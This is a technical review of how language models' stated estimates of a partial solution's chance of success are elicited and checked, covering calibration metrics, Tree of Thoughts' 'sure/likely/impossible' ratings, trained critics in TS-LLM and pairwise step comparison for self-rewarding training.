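# Asking language models how promising a reasoning step is, and whether their stated values are calibrated

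## What is being asked, and how an answer can be checked

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They solve a mathematics problem or repair a program by writing a long series of steps, and often it isn't clear until the end whether the attempt worked. An earlier estimate of whether it will succeed would help a search program choose which of several partial solutions to extend, and help a training procedure assign credit for a success to individual steps. It would also reduce computing costs by allowing hopeless runs to be stopped partway through.

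The standard tool for judging an unfinished solution is a trained critic, a network that has learned from past attempts to output a number predicting how the solution will end. Another method is to show a language model the unfinished solution and ask it, in ordinary prose, how likely the solution is to succeed. The model's reply is called a stated value. This method needs no extra training and works even with models that outsiders can reach only through a text interface. Experiments can test whether stated values are accurate, but the results are easy to misread because a reply of "70%" looks the same whether the model was judging the solution's prospects, the soundness of the last step, or an answer it had already worked out.

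### State, policy and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, set it out for text. The state is the problem together with everything written so far. The policy is the model, with its sampling settings, that will write the rest. Adding a line to a state has only one possible result, a longer text, so all the chance lies in what the policy writes next. The reward arrives at the end, usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a state s is the expected final reward when the policy continues from there:

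V(s) = E[final reward | the policy continues from s]

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is simply the probability of success.

The value of a reasoning step is defined relative to a policy, the model that will continue from that step. The same half-page of algebra might have a value of 0.95 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one. The question "How likely is this to succeed?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on the policy as the basic difference between a value and a reward, and its prompts give the judge the policy's size and average success rate.

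### Four questions about the same step

Suppose the problem is 36 × 25, and the policy is a small model that solves it six times in ten. Here are three first steps it might write, with invented values.

| First step | Correct? | Value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing written yet) | – | 0.6 | – |
| "25 is a quarter of 100, and 36 × 100 is 360." | no | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| "Add up thirty-six 25s: 25, 50, 75 …" | yes | 0.3 | −0.3 |
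| "30 × 25 is 750 and 6 × 25 is 120, so 870." | no | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The true product is 900. Adding up thirty-six 25s is correct, but a small model tends to lose count, so the value falls to 0.3. The line about 360 contains an error, since 36 × 100 is 3,600. But it also contains the best idea available, and the example assumes that this model nearly always redoes the multiplication on its next line and notices the error, so the wrong step raises the chance of success. The error in the last row is in a tidy sum, and the model mostly misses it.

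Step correctness is a question about the mathematics. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a 2026 paper on training step checkers, counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, a definition that does not refer to a policy. The paper also notes that the question becomes less clear after the first error because later steps inherit the mistake, so it labels the whole solution up to a given point instead of each line by itself.

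The value of an unfinished solution is its chance of success from that point, so it reflects the combined effect of every step so far. To isolate the contribution of one step, researchers use the advantage, which for text is the value after the step minus the value before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a search program compares a next step from each of two unfinished solutions. One step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05 and the other raises its solution's chance by 0.20, but the first solution was so much more promising to begin with that it still has the higher value. If the program can keep only a few candidates and ranks them by value alone, it keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. The paper also mentions a step that merely restates the question, which is correct but has an advantage of about zero for a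 capable policy.

A related measure uses the problem alone as the baseline, rather than the previous step. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) define the gain of a partial solution as the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. They measured gains with a group of small "student" models. The students agreed closely when gains were averaged by position in the solution, but only moderately on individual partial solutions, where students of similar ability agreed more. A partial solution that helps a weak student may not help one that would have solved the problem anyway.

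Answer confidence is the probability that a particular answer is correct. In the last row of the table, the answer on the page is 870, which is wrong, so confidence in it should be zero. The value of that state is still 0.2, because the model has not stopped and may still check its sum. The row with the thirty-six 25s has no answer yet, so answer confidence does not apply. Value and answer confidence are the same only once the model has finished, because its answer can no longer change.

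These distinctions also arise outside contrived arithmetic examples. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a step, partway through a model's reasoning, that identifies an earlier claim as wrong. The step is correct, and the model may assign it high confidence, but it may also indicate a lower chance of reaching a successful solution. In this case, a request to "rate your confidence in this step" has no single right answer.

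### A muddle in the training data

The confusion has a long history in work on process reward models, networks that score a solution step by step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote that some researchers use the name for models of step correctness and others for models of value. This is largely because human labels of correctness are expensive, so many groups instead run the policy several times from each step and use the outcomes as labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two versions of these labels. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does.

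The 870 line above has a value of 0.2, so the probability that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. With hard labels, that wrong step would usually be marked as right.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in Alibaba's Qwen team compared models trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by continuations with models trained on 264,000 labelled by people. When the models picked the best of eight finished solutions, continuation labels gave a slightly higher average accuracy, 65.9% against 64.9%. That difference is too small to support a conclusion, especially as a simple majority vote among the eight answers reached 66.2%. When the models had to find the first wrong step in a solution, human labels gave much better results, with an average F1 score (which combines performance on flawed and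 on flawless solutions) of 56.5 against 40.1. Noise in the eight-sample labels may explain part of this gap, but its direction is what one would expect if the models trained on continuation labels had learned to estimate value and the test measured correctness.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, had four open models continue from the steps of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. In the resulting labels, the error appeared too early on questions that a model seldom solves, because its continuations fail even after correct steps. It appeared too late when the model could repair the mistake and still succeed. Ding and colleagues call this noise, which is right if the labels are meant to measure whether steps are correct. But labels meant to estimate a step's value under that model's policy should reflect these failures and repairs.

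### Ways of asking

The simplest request is for a number. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 answers a subtraction problem and then states its confidence, either as a percentage such as "61%" or as a word such as "medium". Verbal answers must be converted to numbers before they can be scored. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaces them evenly from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" becomes 0.67. Tree of Thoughts, an early search method, also has the model choose among verbal labels.

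A third technique reads the model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of having it write a number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability it assigns to the token "True", which they call P(True). This gives a fine-grained number, but many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, instead estimated the probability by sampling the model's verdict repeatedly and counting how often it was "True".

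One can also show the model two possible next steps and ask which is better. This ranks the steps but gives no probability to check against frequencies. If both steps start from the same state, the step with the higher value also has the higher advantage, so the problem that Setlur and colleagues describe does not arise.

The form of the question changes a model's reply, sometimes by a lot. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models identical answers to multiple-choice questions, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models' confidence was higher for answers presented as their own, by 16 percentage points under P(True), 18 when they wrote a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase. The experiment measured only confidence in answers, but apparent authorship probably sometimes affects ratings of half-finished solutions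 too.

A trained critic also starts as a language model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then train the whole network to bring that number close to the rewards that actually followed. A generative critic keeps the language layer, reasons in text and then writes its estimate; the one built by Shan and colleagues ends with an integer from 0 to 10. This estimate looks just like an ordinary model's stated value, but the critic that writes it has been trained on outcomes.

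Kadavath and colleagues built both kinds of judge. Besides P(True), they trained an output layer to predict, from the question alone, the share of the model's own sampled answers that would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". In this report's terms, P(True) is answer confidence and P(IK) is the value of the starting state. They describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. On new kinds of task, the P(IK) predictor separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

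Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that a model's description of itself should agree with its behaviour over many samples, and they treat calibration as one case of that agreement. When the same model is both judge and policy, the value it states is one such self-description.

Instead of asking the model, researchers can use a hidden-state probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations and can pick up information the model would not put into words. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, so it again measured answer confidence. Its scores were well calibrated, and using them to decide when to stop cut token use by 24% without reducing performance. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil,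 2026) shows that such a probe may reveal little about the path to the answer. Among failed solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final correctness missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the solution unrecoverable and 47% of the cases in which another attempt would have succeeded. No single probe tested located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

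### Measuring the true value by sampling

To check a stated value, an experimenter needs something to compare it with. One outcome says very little: a state with a value of 0.9 fails one time in ten. Text has a convenient property here, which Kazemnejad and colleagues exploit. Anyone can feed the same unfinished solution back to the policy and let it finish again, as often as the budget allows. The share of successes among n such continuations is the Monte Carlo value. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and its standard error is

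√( V(1 − V) / n )

For a state with a value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight continuations, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. It is smaller for values near 0 or 1, so at a value of 0.9 it is 0.07 with 20 continuations. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team describe their own use of eight continuations per step as crude. Eight continuations from a state with a value of 0.2 will all fail about 17% of the time, which could make the state look hopeless.

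*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks value estimates against reference values computed from 20 continuations per state. Sampling noise alone would give even a perfect judge an average absolute error of about 0.09 on states with a true value of 0.5.

Advantages are much harder to measure, because each is a difference between two noisy numbers. When the chance of success is near 0.5, 20 continuations on each side of a step give the difference a standard error of 0.16. Reducing that to 0.025 takes 800 continuations on each side. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a sample of mathematics solutions hardly changed the chance of success. Reference values can therefore be quite good for states and still too noisy to show which steps helped.

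### Calibration and discrimination

Stated values can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if they match success rates, so that states rated 70% succeed 70% of the time. They discriminate if states that succeed get higher ratings than states that fail.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, ratings are sorted into groups. ECE is the average gap between the mean rating and the success rate in each group, weighted by group size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. These two methods can give different figures for the same data.

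The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged.

A system can have a low ECE even if its ratings don't separate successes from failures. Tian and colleagues point out that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. It is harder to do well on the Brier score this way, because that score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the rating v and the outcome Y, where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

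It also has a helpful structure. For any one state, write Y − v as (Y − V) + (V − v) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, since Y equals V on average and the rating was fixed before the outcome. What remains, averaged over all states, is

E(Y − v)² = E(V − v)² + E[V(1 − V)]

The first term on the right is the judge's own error. The second is the luck left in the outcomes, which no judge can remove. (With a Monte Carlo value from n continuations in place of the single outcome Y, the luck term shrinks to E[V(1 − V)]/n and the rest stays as it is.)

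The rating v affects only the judge's own error, so the expected penalty is lowest exactly when v = V. For a state with a value of 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 0 gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Absolute error lacks it. For the same state, stating 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 0 gives only 0.30, so a judge trained with absolute error against single outcomes learns to exaggerate. Wu and colleagues use a strictly proper reward to train stated confidence, and they observe that fitting an ordinary critic by squared error to 0-or-1 outcomes already minimises the Brier score.

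### Four states, three judges

The true values of the four states in the multiplication example are, in descending order, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose an experiment visits each state equally often. One judge gives the true values. Another gives 0.5 every time. A third ranks the states correctly but gives values that are much too high, at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Judge | Squared error against V | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
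|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right order, inflated | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The constant judge gives every state the same value, yet its squared error is half that of the inflated judge, which ranks the states perfectly. Its ECE is zero because the four true values happen to average 0.5. But the constant judge would be useless to a search program that had to choose which state to extend, while the inflated judge would work as well as the true values.

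Even the judge with perfect knowledge, in the top row, gets a Brier score of 0.175 and an AUROC of only 0.80, because a state with a value of 0.6 still fails four times in ten. An AUROC of 0.75 would be close to the best possible score on these four states, but mediocre on a set where every outcome was already settled. So results from experiments with different problems or policies can't be compared directly.

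Inflation is also the easier fault to repair. Past outcomes might show that steps a judge rates 0.8 succeed only 30% of the time, and its ratings can then be corrected to match. No such correction can rank steps that all received the same rating. Tian and colleagues did something close to this with verbal categories. They first converted ChatGPT's phrases into probabilities using a survey of what 123 people took such phrases to mean. They then tried using how often answers given with each phrase were correct on held-out questions. On a set of science questions, switching from the survey values to these accuracies cut the ECE from 0.166 to 0.064, but their measure of how well the ratings picked out right answers fell from 0.703 to 0.674.

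## Tree of Thoughts labels, and a trained value model in their place

Asking a language model to rate its own partial solutions became popular with Tree of Thoughts, a search method that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. At the time, models usually produced long solutions by chain of thought, writing steps one after another and never going back, so a bad first step ruined the whole attempt. The researchers' main test was Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number exactly once, to make 24. When GPT-4 played it by chain of thought, about 60% of its attempts could no longer reach 24 after the first operation.

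Tree of Thoughts, from a team at Princeton and DeepMind, keeps several partial solutions and extends the most promising ones. It asks GPT-4 to judge how promising each one is, whereas game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a trained value model.

### One puzzle, step by step

Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) is a tutorial that reproduces the released prompts and runs them with GPT-4 on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8. GPT-4 first lists possible operations, including 1 + 1 = 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 8. From that state it lists six more, including 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves 3 and 8, and 8 − 1 = 7, which leaves 2 and 7.

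The program then shows GPT-4 each set of remaining numbers, along with eight worked examples and the instruction "Evaluate if given numbers can reach 24 (sure/likely/impossible)". (In the paper, the middle label is "maybe".) GPT-4 tries a few calculations before it picks a label. Given 3 and 8, it writes 3 + 8 = 11, then 3 × 8 = 24, then "sure". Given 2 and 7, it tries several calculations, none of which gives 24, and writes "impossible".

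Since GPT-4's replies vary, the program collects three ratings for each state and adds them up, counting 20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible". The state with 3 and 8 left gets "sure" three times and scores 60. The one with 2 and 7 left scores 0.003. The program ranks all the states at the same depth, keeps the best five and has GPT-4 extend those. After the third operation GPT-4 writes out the full equation, and a separate prompt has it judge whether the equation is correct. (On a creative writing task, where plans are hard to score one at a time, the team had GPT-4 vote between them instead.)

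When two numbers are left, GPT-4 does very little estimating, because they give at most six results and it can write most of them out. But three numbers can be combined in 108 ways, counting both orders of subtraction and division, so GPT-4 usually has to guess when three are left.

Two of the worked examples use the label "likely" to mean that a short search found nothing and the numbers were about the right size. Each shows a couple of calculations, followed by the remark "I cannot obtain 24 now, but numbers are within a reasonable range". One has the numbers 5, 7 and 8, which cannot make 24, so the correct label would have been "impossible". The other has 5, 6 and 6, and should have been labelled "sure", because 5 × 6 − 6 = 24.

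### What GPT-4 was judging

The instruction is about whether the numbers *can* reach 24, which is a fact of arithmetic and doesn't depend on the player's policy. For example, 5, 6 and 6 can reach 24 because 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. The value of the state does depend on the policy. If GPT-4 keeps overlooking that solution, the state has a low value even though it is solvable. Solvability and value match only for a player who never misses a solution, and for that player every value is 1 or 0.

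GPT-4 wasn't judging whether the steps were correct either, because the program gives it only the remaining numbers, not the steps that produced them. In the chain-of-thought attempt that Hugging Face prints for the same puzzle, GPT-4 multiplied 2 by 8 to get 16 and then added the 8 again to reach 24. Suppose it had made the same mistake during the tree search and listed 8 and 16 as the remaining numbers. "Sure" would then have been the right reply, since 8 + 16 = 24, even though the puzzle doesn't allow using the 8 twice.

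The prompt for finished equations is meant to catch such cases. It has GPT-4 check that the equation uses each input once and equals 24. At this fourth level of the search, "sure" therefore expresses confidence that the answer is right, whereas at the first three levels it means that a solution exists.

### Reading the weights as probabilities

A comment in the code calls the weights "ad hoc". They can't be probabilities as they stand, since two of the three are 1 or more and the program adds them together. Dividing each total by 60, the maximum, at least puts it between 0 and 1:

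| Three ratings of one state | Total with the released weights | Share of the maximum | Total with weights 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure, sure, sure | 60 | 1.00 | 6 |
| sure, impossible, impossible | 20.002 | 0.33 | 2 |
| likely, likely, likely | 3 | 0.05 | 3 |
| impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 0 |

On this reading, a state that GPT-4 calls "likely" three times out of three has a 5% chance of success, which is not what "likely" means. The weights seem to make more sense as odds. Odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 95%, even odds are 50%, and 0.001 to 1 is about 0.1%. But adding odds is the wrong way to combine them. Three independent estimates of 50% would add up to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, although no estimate was above 50%.

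The weights do determine how the states rank. A single "sure" beats any number of "likely" ratings, and any weight for "sure" above 3 would give the same ranking, so the program would have kept the same five states with a weight of 4 or 4,000 instead of 20. A weight below 3 would have changed the search. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, illustrates the conversion with weights of 2, 1 and 0. With those weights, the two middle rows of the table change places, as the last column shows.

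The released order suits this puzzle because a "sure" usually comes with an equation that reaches 24, while "impossible" may only reflect an incomplete search by GPT-4. Even one "sure" is therefore strong evidence and a good reason to rank a state near the top, but the ranking doesn't measure how often such states succeed.

### What the search achieved

The team tested the method on 100 of the harder puzzles in a list of 1,362 sorted by how long people take to solve them. With chain of thought, GPT-4 solved 4%. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 45% when the program kept one state at each level and 74% when it kept five. With 100 chain-of-thought attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4 solved 49% of them at least once.

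The first jump, from 4% to 45%, wasn't necessarily due to the ratings alone, because the program also made GPT-4 list many possible operations before committing to one. A run that kept the lists but chose from them at random would have separated the two effects, but the team didn't report one. Still, choosing at random among eight or so first operations would probably fail on most hard puzzles, so the ratings must have contributed a good deal.

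The second jump shows their limits. For many of the puzzles that only the wider search solved, the state that led to the solution was probably in the top five but not first. Ties may be part of the reason. Three ratings can produce only ten different totals, and in Hugging Face's version of the code, ties go to the state that comes earlier in the queue.

The team's crossword experiment tested the label "impossible" more directly. GPT-4 filled in 20 five-by-five crosswords one word at a time, and after each word it rated whether each remaining clue could still be answered with the letters in place. If it rated any clue impossible, the program abandoned that grid and returned to an earlier one. With this pruning, the search got 60% of the words right and completed 4 of the 20 puzzles. Without it, the search got 41.5% of the words right and completed 1 puzzle.

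Pruning the states labelled "impossible" helped a lot on average. But the search without pruning reached the correct grid in four puzzles, though it submitted that grid in only one, and the pruned search couldn't solve three of those four within its limit of 100 steps. GPT-4 had trouble with rare and obsolete words. It took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda", and a program that acts on such a rating discards a correct grid. These results don't show how often the "impossible" label was wrong. To find out, one would have to collect the states that received it and check how many were dead ends.

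### A useful heuristic and a calibrated value

A search program can work with quite inaccurate ratings. To keep the best five of 40 states, it needs only their order, as with the inflated judge in the multiplication example, and errors in that order matter only if they change which five are kept. Swapping the second and fourth states makes no difference at that level, nor does misordering the states ranked from twentieth to fortieth. An overrated state takes a place in the top five for a round or two, after which GPT-4 may identify it as a dead end. Tree of Thoughts says that such ratings need only be "approximately helpful for decision making".

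In classical search, a heuristic estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. If it never overestimates that cost, an algorithm such as A* is guaranteed to return the lowest-cost solution. Sharon points out that a rating of how promising a state looks is a different kind of quantity, and that it carries no such guarantee because nobody derived it from the rules of the problem. He suggests treating these scores only as a way to rank states.

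The size of the scores matters when a program compares them with a fixed threshold. Hugging Face's tutorial includes a depth-first version of the Game of 24 search that continues from a state only if its score is at least 3. A state with three "likely" ratings just passes, and a state with two "likely" ratings and one "impossible" doesn't. A search that keeps the top five states discards the rest however inflated the scores are, but Sharon warns that a threshold may remove nothing when the scores are poorly calibrated.

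Other uses require even more from the ratings. Stopping hopeless runs early requires knowing whether a low score means a 1% or a 20% chance of success. Assigning credit to a step requires the difference between two values, and a rise from 3 to 60 on the Tree of Thoughts scale isn't a difference in probability. A solve rate of 74% doesn't show whether the ratings would work for either purpose.

The labels in Game of 24 would have been easy to check. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, worked out the full tree of possible moves for the puzzles and found that it contains 3,698 states on average, which a laptop can search exhaustively in moments. The Tree of Thoughts paper could have checked whether 24 was reachable from each state GPT-4 rated, and then reported how often "sure", "likely" and "impossible" were right. This would have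 tested the labels as judgements of solvability. Testing them as values would have taken more computation, because it requires a Monte Carlo value for each state.

### Keeping the search and swapping the judge

Prompted ratings require a model good enough to give them. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) made this requirement their main criticism of Tree of Thoughts and of Reasoning via Planning, a similar method from the same year. Their system, TS-LLM, follows AlphaZero in using a trained critic. One of their experiments keeps the search the same and changes only the source of the ratings.

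For the policy, they fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, on each task. For Game of 24, they used the 1,000 easiest puzzles in the list for training and the 362 hardest for testing. They also used GSM8K, which has about 7,500 school-level word problems for training and 1,300 for testing.

They built the critic from a second copy of the same base model. They had the policy attempt the training problems, marked each attempt +1 if its answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and trained the critic by squared error to predict that mark from every step along the way. With marks of +1 and −1, the ideal output for a state of value V is

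v = (+1)·V + (−1)·(1 − V) = 2V − 1

so an output of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of success.

At each step the policy proposed up to 20 continuations for Game of 24, or six for GSM8K, and the search kept only the one with the highest rating. The other judges were LLaMA2-7B and GPT-3.5, each prompted with a few worked examples. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Policy | Judge | Game of 24 | GSM8K |
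|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | prompted LLaMA | 9.2 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | prompted GPT-3.5 | 21.0 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | trained critic | 64.8 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | prompted GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | trained critic | 19.1 | 74.0 |

With the LLaMA policy, the trained critic guided the search much better than the prompted models did. On Game of 24, its search was three times as accurate as the one guided by GPT-3.5, a much stronger model in general. The search guided by prompted LLaMA did worse than the same policy with no judge, which solved 12.7% of the puzzles and 41.4% of the word problems by writing its most probable solution straight through. LLaMA's ratings clearly gave the search no useful guidance, but this doesn't prove they were worse than random, because the search sampled its steps with some randomness and the straight-through run had none.

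Feng and colleagues describe the trained critic as dominant in every setting, which overstates the two GPT-3.5 comparisons, since either difference could easily be due to chance. With 362 puzzles, the difference between 15.5% and 19.1% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, assuming the two runs are independent. On GSM8K, the difference is 1.3 points and the standard error is about 1.7.

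The advantage may have shrunk because value depends on the policy. The critic had learned how LLaMA's partial solutions turn out, and GPT-3.5 writes differently and makes different mistakes. Or perhaps no judge could have done much better. If GPT-3.5's proposals for a hard puzzle contain no good first move, perfect ratings won't help, and on GSM8K it solved most problems anyway. A run with a perfect judge would distinguish between these explanations, and for Game of 24 at least, that judge would be easy to write as a short program.

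### What else differed between the judges

The biggest difference was training data. The critic learned from up to 51 attempts at each training problem, or as many as 51,000 in total for Game of 24 and over 380,000 for GSM8K, while the prompted judges had a handful of examples. So the experiment compares a judge trained on the task with judges that weren't, which doesn't settle whether a value should be a number or words. The natural control is a language model trained on the same outcomes to write its estimate as text. Feng and colleagues didn't build one, though others later did.

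The most informative comparison is between prompted LLaMA, at 9.2% on Game of 24, and the trained critic, at 64.8%, because both started from the same base model. A network of that size can evidently learn to tell good states from bad ones in this puzzle. The accuracies don't show whether the original model already had some of that ability and the prompt failed to bring it out, or whether training created it.

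Feng and colleagues also used different numbers of ratings, taking three from LLaMA for each state but only one from GPT-3.5. If that one rating was a choice among three labels, as in Tree of Thoughts, 20 candidate steps fell into at most three groups, and many choices were between tied steps. The critic outputs a decimal number, so its scores almost never tie. Some of the gap between 21.0% and 64.8% may therefore be due to the coarse scale, and averaging more ratings could have narrowed the gap.

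The models are also old, with the GPT-3.5 version dating from June 2023 and LLaMA2-7B from July 2023. GPT-4, which produced the original Tree of Thoughts results, wasn't among the judges. Its 74% isn't comparable with the 64.8% here either, because the test puzzles were different and Feng and colleagues' training set included the 100 puzzles that the Tree of Thoughts team had used for testing. The results are good evidence of what a prompt could get from mid-2023 models, but they provide little evidence about models several generations later, for which direct measurements of error now exist.

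Solve rates are also an indirect way to measure a judge. Feng and colleagues kept the policy and the trained critic fixed and varied how many continuations the policy could propose at each step of Game of 24. Accuracy was 43.2% with six, 64.8% with 20 and 74.6% with 50. A large difference in solve rates therefore doesn't by itself show that one judge is better than another.

Another comparison in the same paper helps show whether the critic's judgement of unfinished work was what helped. Feng and colleagues also trained a network to score complete answers and used its scores to weight a vote among several full solutions from the policy. On GSM8K this reached 52.3%, against 52.5% for the guided search with about the same amount of generated text, so rating partial solutions added nothing measurable. An unweighted majority vote got 46.8%, slightly more than the search guided by GPT-3.5. On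 Game of 24, the weighted vote reached 50.6%, 14 points below the guided search, even though it used more text. This fits the puzzle, where a wrong first operation usually makes a correct solution impossible and full attempts that share it are wasted.

The experiment also didn't test whether the trained critic was calibrated, and there is reason to doubt it. Feng and colleagues removed duplicate solutions before training. Suppose the policy attempts a problem 100 times, writing one particular wrong solution 60 times and each of two right ones 20 times. Its success rate is 40%, but once duplicates are removed, two of the three remaining solutions are right, so the critic is trained to predict 67%. The attempts also came from three stages of the policy's fine-tuning, so they reflected two earlier versions as well as the final one. Neither choice necessarily hurts the ranking much, and variety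 in the training data may even improve it. But because of these choices, the critic's outputs no longer estimate the final policy's success rate, even though the formula above suggests they should.

### Later uses of prompted judges

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator*, a later paper from 2024, supports the general point that whether a tree search is worth running depends on the discriminator, the component that tells good candidates from bad ones. In Feng and colleagues' LLaMA results, the same search either fell below plain chain of thought or far exceeded it, depending on what did the rating.

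Many groups have since moved to trained judges. The systems Sharon reviews include separate discriminator models, process reward models and networks trained to estimate the value of an action. None computes its estimates from an explicit model of the problem, even where a program could. Several can run a simulator or evaluate an expression, but only do so to check finished solutions.

Prompted ratings are still used alongside these. The model usually writes some reasoning before giving its rating, as in the original Game of 24 prompt. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) observes that search methods normally prompt for this reasoning because it improves the rating, then discard the reasoning.

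The form of the model's reply is still a weak point. Hamm and Ajanovic, in their own version of Tree of Thoughts, wanted the model to score how new each state was compared with the states already visited, so that they could drop repetitive ones. In preliminary tests, language models struggled to express differences in novelty as whole numbers, so the researchers asked a yes-or-no question instead. Novelty is different from value, so the finding may not carry over to value estimates. But the Tree of Thoughts team also moved from numbers to coarse labels in 2023, and a yes or a no gives a search program even less to rank by than their "sure", "likely" and "impossible".

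## Asking which of two next steps is better

A language model that can't tell whether a step deserves a 6 or a 7 out of 10 may still recognize which of two steps is better. Tree of Thoughts used votes to choose between whole plans, and *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) compares intermediate steps in a knockout tournament. The program pairs the candidate steps at random and has a language model compare each pair several times, because single comparisons are noisy. It then drops the losers and repeats the process until a few candidates remain.

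### Training a model on its own comparisons

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turn such comparisons into training data. They give their judge a mathematics problem, the steps so far and two possible next steps, A and B. They instruct it to consider "correctness and helpfulness", to ignore the order and length of the steps, and to explain its judgement before choosing A or B, with no option to declare a tie.

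The prompt doesn't mention the chance of success or the policy that will continue from the step. Helpfulness might mean value, but the judge has to decide how much helpfulness matters when it conflicts with correctness, as with the wrong but useful line about 360 in the multiplication example.

The same model writes the solutions and judges them, so it first needs examples of both tasks. For writing, the team used 28,889 worked solutions divided into steps. For judging, they trained a separate process reward model on PRM800K, a set of human labels of step correctness, and ran a tree search. At each point in the search, they took the candidate steps that the reward model rated most and least likely to be right, and had OpenAI's o1 compare the two in both orders. They kept a pair only if o1 preferred the same step both times and the reward model had also rated that step higher. That left 4,679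 pairs, of which they set aside 500 for testing. The judge's training preferences therefore came from correctness labels and o1's judgments, not from how often continuations succeeded.

After this preparation, the model works through new problems. At each point it writes six candidate steps, compares them in pairs and counts each one's wins. It continues from the step with the most wins, and the steps with the most and fewest wins become a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred step relative to the rejected one. The updated model repeats the process on more problems, for three rounds in all.

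The team started from two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after the preparation and again after the three rounds. They compared their method with an older one in which the model scores whole solutions.

| Model | What it judged | Before the rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | pairs of steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
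| 72 billion parameters | pairs of steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |
| 72 billion parameters | whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |

These averages give every benchmark equal weight, though two of the six have only 30 and 40 problems. The larger model solved eight more problems than before on those two, which accounts for about four-fifths of its average gain. Zhang and colleagues report gains of only 0.8 to 2.3 points on the other four. The smaller model's results are more convincing because they include a gain of 3.8 points on MATH, a much larger set of competition problems.

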